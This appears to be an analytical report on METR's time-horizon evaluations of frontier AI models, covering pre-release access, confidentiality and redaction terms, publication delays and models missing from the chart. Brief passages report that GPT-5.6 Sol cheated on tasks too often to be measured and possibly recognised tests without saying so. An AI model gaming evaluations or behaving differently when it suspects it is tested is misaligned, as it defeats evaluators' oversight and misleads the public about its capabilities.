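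Ten business days are two calendar weeks, which is at the upper end of the minimum METR needs to measure a time horizon. METR could in principle have run its usual suite on both models, but the effort would probably have been wasted because the older Mythos Preview had already reached the suite's ceiling. A speedrun avoids this ceiling because a stronger model can keep improving its score with a faster result. However, converting a speedrun result into hours of human work requires timing people on comparable tasks.

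The last of the three was Claude Mythos 5.2. METR completed its observations on 23 September, one day after the release of Opus 5.5, so it may well have been testing both models at once. METR ranked Mythos 5.2 above Fable 5.1 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D.

Anthropic released the model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and METR published its summary the same day. By then METR's observations were 47 days old. They also concerned an early snapshot, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of a deeper investigation inside the company, calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic could have continued to improve the model after those observations, so the version released in November may have been more capable. The summary is therefore best read as a judgment about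 what Anthropic had in September.

### GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4

METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, its successor GPT-6.2 or Google's Gemini 4. That is weak evidence that METR lacked access to them, because the list also omits Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, all of which METR tested before release.

OpenAI did give other evaluators early access to at least one of the three models. The alignment and monitoring sections of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, include external evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, three days before METR's update on model capabilities.

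METR measured GPT-6 Astra for that update, but Kinniment and colleagues describe their results as evaluations of public models, and METR could have obtained them entirely after launch. There is even less evidence that METR had pre-release access to Gemini 4. METR has measured earlier Gemini models, but none of the 12 partnerships it lists is with Google.

It is therefore unclear whether METR had access to any of these three models before launch. No time horizon for them appeared before release, so readers of the chart had no independent measurement when the models came out.

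### Access for other evaluators

Government institutes, like METR, have tested models before release. Britain's UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August for access before and after launch. UK AISI has remained a regular evaluator. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the Mythos 5.2 system card has separate sections on testing by UK AISI and METR.

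Access can mainly be compared by its quality, since the number of days is rarely public. A government body can also receive a snapshot much weaker than the final model, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview. Apollo and METR both had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, but Apollo had a different problem. According to Transformer, Apollo found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without mentioning it, in which case its behavior in the tests would be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. More days of the same access would not easily show which explanation is right.

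None of these evaluators provides a substitute for METR's series. They lack METR's private tasks, and before release they mostly test other things, such as whether a model behaves deceptively or whether people can monitor its reasoning.

### Which problems would more access have solved?

Longer access to the same model would probably have produced a usable result for o1-preview, because METR was still finding fixable failures when its access ended. The same is true to a lesser degree of o3, which METR tested only with simple scaffolds. For Claude Mythos 5, extra days would have achieved little without harder tasks. For Sol, METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, or a model that cheated less.

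If evaluators have only an early snapshot of a model, more time with it does not solve the problem that the final version may differ. They need to run their tests on the final version, or at least run a short second test on it to check how much has changed. A developer that finishes its model just before launch would have to delay the release to give evaluators a long window with the final version. A reasonable compromise would be to test an early snapshot first, then repeat a few informative tasks on the final version.

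Between 2024 and 2026, METR went from mostly lacking time to more often lacking suitable tasks. Its earlier estimates were probably too low, by an amount that more elicitation would have revealed. The shortage of tasks left the later estimates with no meaningful upper limit. This is the worse problem for detecting acceleration, because a model slightly above the trend and one far above it would both appear as "at least 16 hours".

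| Model and date of report | Access before release | Tasks | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | Early snapshots; no fine-tuning of GPT-4 | Copying itself and gathering resources | Judged unable to do so | Access |
| o1-preview and o1-mini, September 2024 | About ten days | Autonomy and AI research | No upper bound | Access |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | One week; earlier snapshot | Pre-release capability tests | Preliminary findings | Access |
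| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | "Relatively short time" | Original and updated task sets | 1 h 32 min for o3 | Access: little elicitation |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Reasoning; developer's assurances | Time-horizon suite | 2 h 17 min | Reliance on assurances |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | More than eight days; developer's assurances | 170 tasks | 2 h 42 min (75 to 350 min) | Reliance on assurances |
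| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Limited window in March; early snapshot | Time Horizon 1.1 | At least 16 h (8.5 to 55 h) | Tasks, then access |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | API | 38 hard tasks | No upper bound | Tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final snapshot; "railfree" version; raw reasoning | Time Horizon 1.1 | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | Model's conduct |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days; visible reasoning | Small set, plus 212 scores from Anthropic | Preliminary AI R&D assessment | Tasks; reliance on developer's data |
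| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days | Five tasks | Preliminary AI R&D assessment | Tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | API; early snapshot, assessed by 23 September | Mainly Budget NanoGPT Speedrun | Substantial step above Fable 5.1 | Tasks and access |

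## What can a developer decide about what is published, and when?

A developer has far more say over what METR publishes about an unreleased model than about a released one. Before launch, METR depends on the company for access, and the contract may let the company edit METR's text, remove evidence from it or block its publication. After launch, METR can test the model like any other customer. But METR adds a model to its chart only once the model is public, so the launch date is normally the earliest a time horizon can appear there. A company can therefore delay the measurement's appearance by launching later, even if it has no objection to what METR writes.

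### Silence before release

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep what it learns private. To honour such agreements, METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. The most restricted level covers the capabilities of unreleased models, the timing of evaluations and the name of the developer, and only the researchers directly involved may discuss it. They refer to models by animal codenames even when both people in a conversation know which model they mean. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

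Some of the rules cover less obvious leaks. METR staff should not forecast on public prediction markets about matters on which they may have inside information. They also should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because after a few honest denials, refusing to answer about another model would reveal that METR has access to it.

As a result, when a model is missing from the chart, readers can't tell whether METR is waiting for the launch, still checking its runs, or not testing the model at all. The same rule helps explain why it is unclear whether METR had early access to GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

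METR also asks its staff not to say, outside official communications, that no lab is close to doing a particular task. If an employee said this in January and declined to repeat it in March, listeners could guess that a new model had changed the answer. The rule protects the developer's secret, but it also removes an informal way the public might have learned early about a sudden advance.

### Three sets of terms

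The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol gave the developer the most formal power. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post before it appeared. According to METR, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on information that had become public.

Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 were different. METR drafted a summary for each model, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic included the text in its system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, and METR reproduced it on its own site. The sign-off means that Anthropic could not attribute statements to METR that METR had not approved, but it does not by itself give METR the right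 to publish a sentence that Anthropic has cut.

The November 2026 report on the pace of research at Anthropic drew on much more internal information. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms were in line with an approach to transparency that METR had published on 14 October. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster.

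METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because clearly describing some redactions would have revealed the confidential information. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions more serious because readers cannot judge how METR chose between them without seeing the evidence.

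| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Report on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | September and November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Developer's right | Approve the post | Review and edit the summary | Redact non-public information |
| METR's protection | Free use of information that is now public | Sign-off on the final text | Right to disclose redactions and their importance |
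| When METR published | Before deployment | On launch day | One week after its access ended |

These terms have not moved steadily toward more independence. METR published the Mythos 5.2 summary, which Anthropic could edit, four days after the report that Anthropic could only redact. The difference seems to depend on the type of work, since the summary was a short contribution to Anthropic's own document and the report was METR's own investigation.

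### Why a horizon waits for the launch

For the time-horizon chart, METR has one policy for all models. It publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate that it can stand behind. If R is the release date and E is the date on which METR has a sound estimate, the earliest publication date P is the later of the two:

P = max(R, E)

The developer chooses R. It also influences E, because METR needs at least one to two weeks from the day it gets access. An invented model shows how much a company can change with these two dates alone, assuming that a measurement takes 14 days:

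| Case | Access begins | Estimate ready | Release and publication | Publication lag | Time METR holds the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | 1 May | 15 May | Both on 1 June | 0 days | 17 days |
| Early access, launch postponed | 1 May | 15 May | Both on 22 June | 0 days | 38 days |
| Access only at launch | 1 June | 15 June | 1 June and 15 June | 14 days | 0 days |

In the postponed case, METR knows the horizon for more than five weeks before anyone else outside the company does, yet the publication lag is zero. A reader who judged timeliness by the lag alone would think the system had worked perfectly. In the last case, the lag is two weeks, although METR publishes as soon as it can. The company exercises no legal right in any of the three cases.

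There are good reasons for the policy. Announcing a result earlier would reveal an unannounced product, and few companies would then give METR early access. The result might also describe a version of the model that the company later changes. And because the rule is the same for every model, neither METR nor a developer can publish flattering results early and delay the others.

METR alone decides when an estimate is good enough, and waiting for that can itself cause a long delay. If progress accelerated, the first models to show it would probably be near the limit of what the task suite can measure, so METR's caution would delay the estimates that matter most. Publishing a bad estimate quickly would be worse, but METR can report the problem without waiting to solve it, as it did with Sol.

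The Sol post also shows that a developer can allow independent results to come out before launch by waiving confidentiality. METR could publish its three incompatible estimates before OpenAI deployed the model because OpenAI approved the post.

### What the terms can do to timing

An approval right affects timing most when it has no deadline. METR's note on the Sol evaluation mentions no deadline, so in principle OpenAI could have held the post back for as long as it depended on private information. This would have done limited damage to a time-horizon measurement, because METR could have rerun its tasks through the ordinary API once the model was public. That would have taken perhaps two weeks and a large number of tokens. METR might have lost access to the model's raw reasoning, which would have made cheating harder to find, but it could still have produced an estimate. If OpenAI had instead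 blocked conclusions drawn from internal documents, METR could not have recovered them this way, because releasing a model does not make those documents public.

A developer's right to edit a summary could delay publication by adding rounds of correspondence. Any such delay is hard to separate from the wait for the system card, which normally appears with the model. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 were 47 days old when it published them, but nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic's editing caused the delay. METR may have been waiting for the launch.

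Redaction mainly affects what is published rather than when, since the rest of a report can go ahead. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. The report came out on 5 November, so its redaction, the heaviest on record, either took place in the week after the access ended or overlapped with the work.

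Redaction can still delay individual facts by months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public learned of the difference in November, when METR was able to write about it.

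A notice period is much less open-ended than an approval right. METR used one for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy one week before the planned publication date, and made minor edits in response to their comments. The publication date did not depend on their replies.

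METR also designed the study to examine companies at regular intervals, regardless of their model releases. Even so, the report appeared on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed on 16 March. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Although the study had removed companies' approval of the final text, each company still approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR does not break down the 64 days, so it is unclear how many of them the companies used.

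A company could also leave the study without any announcement, as long as it had not yet approved any of its information for publication. This is a stronger power than being able to delay publication, because the report would not have mentioned the company and readers would have had no reason to suspect that it had taken part.

### Have developers used the power to block?

There is clear evidence that a developer has used the right to redact, but METR's published accounts contain no evidence that one has used the right to block publication. OpenAI's review of the Sol post did not lead METR to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information and intellectual property, not to approve METR's views on safety.

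Anthropic had even more explicit power over a review that METR published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its feedback, METR made only minor wording edits, clarifications and a methodological improvement, and changed none of its conclusions. This is fairly good evidence of restraint, because the review was critical and Anthropic had a reason to interfere.

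The right to redact also did not keep disagreement out of a companion to the November report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

All of this evidence comes from published reports. If a company had completely blocked a report and the NDA had also covered the block, the public record would look the same. This is why METR's right to disclose redactions matters. Under the November terms, METR would have breached its own stated approach by not disclosing an important redaction, so readers can treat the lack of a disclosure as evidence that there wasn't one, which they couldn't do under an ordinary NDA.

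The quality of disclosures about redactions depends on who decides which redactions are important. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgment subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

### METR's defence and its warning

METR considers it very reasonable for companies to check reports before publication. A developer will share technical details only if it can trust the outside evaluator not to pass them on, and an evaluator can reveal a trade secret by accident. METR called the Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and supports trying such arrangements before adding the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

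In the same note, METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", because OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. Even if METR is right that OpenAI behaved well, the arrangement may offer no protection against a company that behaves badly. An informal understanding is least reliable when the result would be most damaging, for example if an evaluator found that a model about to launch was far above the trend.

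Anthropic makes a similar case for secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company's answer is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, but Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

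A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that readers must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' scientific judgment, because a report should contain enough evidence for readers to form their own. Cotra adds that openness lets outsiders see which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra concedes that capacity and intellectual property rule out perfect transparency. For instance, METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or the code.

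The November report fell well short of that standard. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. That argument is serious if rapid progress is itself the danger, but it is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't assess it without seeing those details.

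The argument for withholding information from competitors is much weaker for a time horizon. Data on training methods or computing power could help a competitor build a better model, whereas a horizon shows only how well a model performs on METR's tasks. Publishing a horizon early could still alert competitors to a coming product, but that justifies withholding it only until the launch.

### Payment, tokens and goodwill

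METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. These rules remove the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an evaluator softens a finding to keep a paying client.

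OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have all given METR access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic also supplied tokens for the November report, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

By a rough estimate, measuring one time horizon takes 5 to 32 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million output tokens. Even if every token cost only the input price, buying the tokens for one measurement would cost $40,000 to $256,000. A nonprofit could pay that for a few important models, but probably not for every release, restart and experiment with scaffolds. Without free tokens, METR would likely measure fewer models or use smaller budgets per run.

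Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from the companies, but it can't do any pre-release work without their cooperation, because it can't buy access to a model that a company has not released. More pre-release work is on the way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November.

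METR has described how this dependence affects its behavior. In the Frontier Risk Report, it said that its need for good working relationships was one reason it let companies leave silently and objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. No contract required this restraint, so the legal terms alone don't show it.

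The time-horizon chart leaves less room for such tact, because it shows competing companies' models side by side and is made by a fixed procedure. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can refit the curve and challenge the result, as several have done. METR still chooses which models to measure and how soon to start.

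## How late do measurements appear, and which models are missing?

METR published time horizons for 17 leading models released between February 2025 and September 2026, a median of 25 days after each model's release. The fastest results came on launch day, and the slowest took 78 days. These figures exclude models that METR did not measure, which in 2026 included some of the strongest. METR apparently added no new points to its chart between 8 May and 20 November 2026.

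### Measured lags

METR's log of updates is a poor record of what readers could see in 2025. The results page went live only on 6 February 2026, so METR must have added the earlier entries later. The first entry, for DeepSeek-R1, is dated 6 March 2025, almost two weeks before METR introduced the time-horizon measure.

Two of the log's entries make METR look much faster than it was. The entries for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are dated 6 August and 30 September 2025, one day after each model's release, but METR announced the estimates on 2 September and 9 October. The log also omits the horizons METR published for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entries from February 2026 onward are more reliable because METR made them at about the time of the events.

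The publication dates below come from the log, except where METR's announcement or paper gives a different date. The table leaves out small models and models that anyone can download. "Not known" means there is no public evidence that METR tested the model before launch. METR may still have tested it, since its confidentiality rules could prevent disclosure.

| Model | Release | Horizon published | Lag (days) | Pre-release access |
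|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 19 March 2025 | 23 | Not known |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 40 | Not known |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 | Not known |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 28 | Not known |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 10 | Not known |
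| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 | Not known |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 | Not known |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 | Not known |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | Not known |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 | Not known |
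| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 | Not known |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 | Not known |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 78 | Not known |

The date for Grok 4 is doubtful because it comes from one of the entries METR filled in later. If the true lag were twice as long, the median for all 17 models would still be 25 days.

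The average lag between a model's release and its measurement grew from 16 days for the seven models released before November 2025 to 39 days for the ten released since then. Part of the increase probably comes from METR's change of task suite in January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had two of the longest lags, and METR added both within a week of introducing Time Horizon 1.1. It may have delayed measuring them until it could use the new tasks.

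Time-horizon measurements for both Gemini models appeared at least 55 days after release. METR lists no partnership with Google, which might explain the delay, but two models are too few to show a pattern.

### Does early access shorten the lag?

The four models that METR is known to have tested before launch had lags of 0, 0, 0 and 31 days. The other 13 had lags of 10 to 78 days, with a median of 28. This fits the expectation that an evaluator who starts earlier finishes earlier, but four models is a very small sample. The three with no lag also all came from OpenAI in 2025, when METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure the best models.

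Measurement of Claude Mythos Preview started early, but its time horizon appeared a month after launch, and only as a lower bound. An early start may therefore not be enough for a timely, precise estimate.

The comparison also makes early access look more effective than it has been, because it leaves out tests that produced no time horizon. Since the start of 2025, METR has tested at least ten models before release, counting o3 and the smaller o4-mini as one. Only three had a horizon on launch day. METR never tried to measure one for some of the others, including the three Anthropic models it assessed in autumn 2026.

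Without early access, the shortest lags are 10 and 11 days, about as fast as METR's one-to-two-week process allows. The median lag is 28 days, and that process accounts for at most half of it. The rest could be time in a queue, extra checks or a change of task suite. METR warns that there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it, but it does not publish the start dates that outsiders would need to separate these causes.

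### The gap in 2026

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026. Copies of the page from 13 August and 2 September have identical logs, both ending with that entry, so the chart went at least 117 days without a new model.

Nothing suggests that METR added a model in the following weeks either. Poleg runs a chart from METR's results file and expects monthly updates, but on 1 September the chart's latest observation was still from April, and it covered 26 models. Nguyen and Fithian also analysed 26 models in their paper of 8 October, though this is weaker evidence because they may have downloaded the data some time before. METR most likely added no models until it released a new version on 20 November, 196 days after the last addition. The longest previous gap in the log was 72 days, in spring 2025.

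By 19 November, the newest model on the chart was more than seven months old, and the estimate of its horizon was only a lower bound. If the best horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, it grew about three and a half times during the gap.

METR published other evidence in this period, but the chart did not change. On 26 June, for example, METR (2026) gave three incompatible horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated too often for a robust measurement.

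Several leading models came out during the gap. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models were public by early September, but METR's chart had no points for them.

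Other evidence about GPT-6 Astra arrived much faster. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, included the company's own benchmark results for software engineering, science and computer use. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a launch-day review, describes how a team with early access used more than 20 billion tokens to try the model on practical tasks. METR might have needed no more than that, given the rough estimate of 5 to 32 billion tokens for one time horizon. Neither source could replace METR's measurement, since one came from the developer and the other was an informal trial, but they show that someone had tokens and a few weeks of access.

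Some people filled the gap by converting other scores into time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) quotes one such estimate, based on ECI, which put the best horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. This appears to be an 80% horizon, because Naam calls it 177 times Google's internal figure, which Faisal gives as about nine minutes at 80% success.

If so, the reconstruction was probably too high. In METR's early data, 50% horizons were four to six times longer than 80% horizons. Applying that ratio to 26.7 hours gives a 50% horizon of about 107 to 160 hours. According to Faisal, METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, or 40 hours. The comparison is rough because the ratio may have changed for newer models and METR used different tasks in November. Naam quotes the reconstruction to criticise it, and argues that such estimates greatly exceed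 what AI can do on real work inside companies.

### Models without a horizon

In August and September 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent models that had no time horizon. Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not listed, had no usable horizon either.

The November update added a horizon for at least one of the missing models, GPT-6 Astra. Faisal and Newsroom America mention no horizon for the three models on METR's list. Faisal does report a result for Claude Opus 5.5, but only on the hand-scored task of designing AI evaluations. Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

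| Model | METR's evidence before 20 November 2026 | Reported result in the November update |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None; named as missing | None |
| Grok 4.3 | None; named as missing | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None; named as missing | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Test on 38 hard tasks, no upper bound | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Three incompatible estimates | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No horizon | None |
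| Claude Opus 5.5 | AI R&D assessment | Judgment task only |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | About one working week |

The median lag of 25 days is too low because it leaves out these models. The first six models in the table were all public before GPT-6 Astra. If the chart gained no points before 20 November, each went unmeasured for longer than Astra's 78 days, whether or not METR measured it later. Adding six lags of more than 78 days to the 17 known lags raises the median to 36 days.

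### Why METR skips models or publishes late

METR tells readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". It tries to evaluate notable releases but has limited capacity and does not promise to cover them all. It tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI, although it sometimes measures a model for research or out of curiosity. It publishes a time horizon only if it is confident in the estimate.

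Limited capacity is a plausible explanation for much of the gap in 2026, because METR was busy with other work. Between May and November it published a risk report on four companies, evaluated at least five models before release, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and investigated the pace of research inside Anthropic. It also built a harder set of tasks for the chart itself.

This matched plans METR had already announced. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes its aim to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk across the industry. METR was also measuring capabilities and researching how to monitor AI behavior. A late point on the chart can therefore mean that METR's staff were studying the same companies in a different way.

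Capacity does not explain every omission. METR spent time on Mythos 5 and Sol but did not get a time horizon it trusted. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update acknowledges the wider problem, describing capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR has not explained which reason applied to Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

The reasons models are missing affect the trend differently. If METR is short of staff and puts the riskiest models first, it will mostly skip weaker ones, which does little harm. Its standard for a trustworthy estimate does more harm, because by mid-2026 the best models had reached the limit of the task suite, and the standard was keeping the most informative points off the chart.

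### Which omissions matter?

Skipping a weak model does almost no harm. METR estimated Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon at 39 minutes in summer 2025, when o3 already had a horizon of about an hour and a half. The result interested people who used Gemini, but it did not change the longest measured horizon.

Skipping a model that sets a record is much worse. Suppose that five invented models come out in one year, and that the evaluator measures all but one of them:

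| Model | Release | True horizon | Longest horizon on the chart if C is missing | Longest horizon on the chart if D is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| B | May | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| C | June | 5 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| D | July | 20 hours | 20 hours | 8 hours |
| E | November | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Leaving out C changes nothing, but leaving out D permanently removes a large jump in July from the chart. The longest horizon then goes from 8 hours in May to 24 hours in November, a doubling time of 3.8 months. That is close to the four-month doubling time between A and B, so growth looks steady over the year even though most of the progress came in two months.

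Claude Opus 4.6 set a time-horizon record, which METR measured quickly, and the result changed at least one expert's mind. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The longest horizon METR had published by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 had been public for 34 days and Gemini 3 Pro for 57, but METR had not yet published a horizon for either.

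METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. After a correction in March, the estimate was about 12 hours, more than double that for a model two and a half months older. By 5 March Cotra considered the January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative", though without taking the exact number literally. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, was close to Cotra's 80th percentile. If METR had skipped Opus 4.6, Cotra would have had to wait for similar evidence from another model, perhaps until Mythos Preview in May.

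It is hard to tell whether Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 would have set a record, because METR could give only a minimum for Mythos Preview's time horizon. If both models were below Mythos Preview's true horizon, leaving them out did not change the frontier. Grok 4.3 is probably the least important of the three omissions, since xAI's models have seldom led METR's chart.

Claude Fable 5.1 may be the most important omission. It was behind GPT-6 Astra on the overall ECI, but Lee also gives scores for software engineering alone, where Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Fable 5.1 was available before Astra and, because METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly software tasks, could have had a longer horizon. If so, a chart with Astra but not Fable 5.1 would show the frontier too low and the increase too late.

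### Corrections to published values

A published horizon may also change later. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later, on 3 March 2026, METR corrected its curve fitting and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The difference equals about one month of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The same correction slightly raised the 80% horizons of recent models.

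The change was small compared with the model's confidence interval, but the same mistake had also slightly distorted the trend's slope.

Other values have gone up. METR gave o3 a horizon of about 92 minutes on launch day, while a later version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues puts it at around 110 minutes, about 20% higher. If a comparison between o3 and a new model uses different versions of the measurement, part of the apparent progress will come from the revision.

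A change to the task suite revises many estimates at once. METR's log lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max twice, on 19 November 2025 and again on 3 February 2026, just after METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that revision added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR kept the original series on its page as a separate chart, so readers can still compare the old values with one another.

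The figures from November 2026 may need larger revisions than these. According to Faisal, most human completion times in the new suite are estimates rather than timed attempts, up from 29% in the previous suite. If people actually need 30 hours for tasks that METR listed as 40, the horizons of the models that complete them will fall by about a quarter, even if no model's results change.

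## What does a series of public models miss about models kept inside companies?

METR's chart would lag behind the most capable models in existence even if METR measured every release on launch day, because a company's staff use a new model before customers can. During that time, the world's best model may be missing from the chart. By the time METR adds it, the staff may already be using the next model.

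A lead that never changed would do little harm. If every company released every model exactly two months after its staff first used it, the public trend line would run two months behind the internal one, with the same doubling time. A changing lead alters the slope:

D_public = D / (1 − g)

The public doubling time is D / (1 − g), where D is the doubling time inside the companies and g is the number of months by which their lead over public models grows each month. Suppose, as an invented example, that D falls from four months to three, and that over the next year the lead grows from one month to four. Then g is 0.25 and the public doubling time is 3 / 0.75, or four months, so the public series would show no acceleration. A shrinking lead makes progress look faster in the public series than it is inside the companies.

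A company's staff may also get more out of a model than customers do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose figure that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. A time horizon measured with a fixed token budget does not capture what a company can achieve by using more tokens.

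### How long is the internal lead?

Companies rarely say publicly when their staff first used a model. Staff normally have a model before outside testers do, so the date testers got access gives a minimum for how long before release staff had it. A staff survey can also give a minimum. The Decoder reports that in March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview had increased their output, so they were using it before its release on 7 April.

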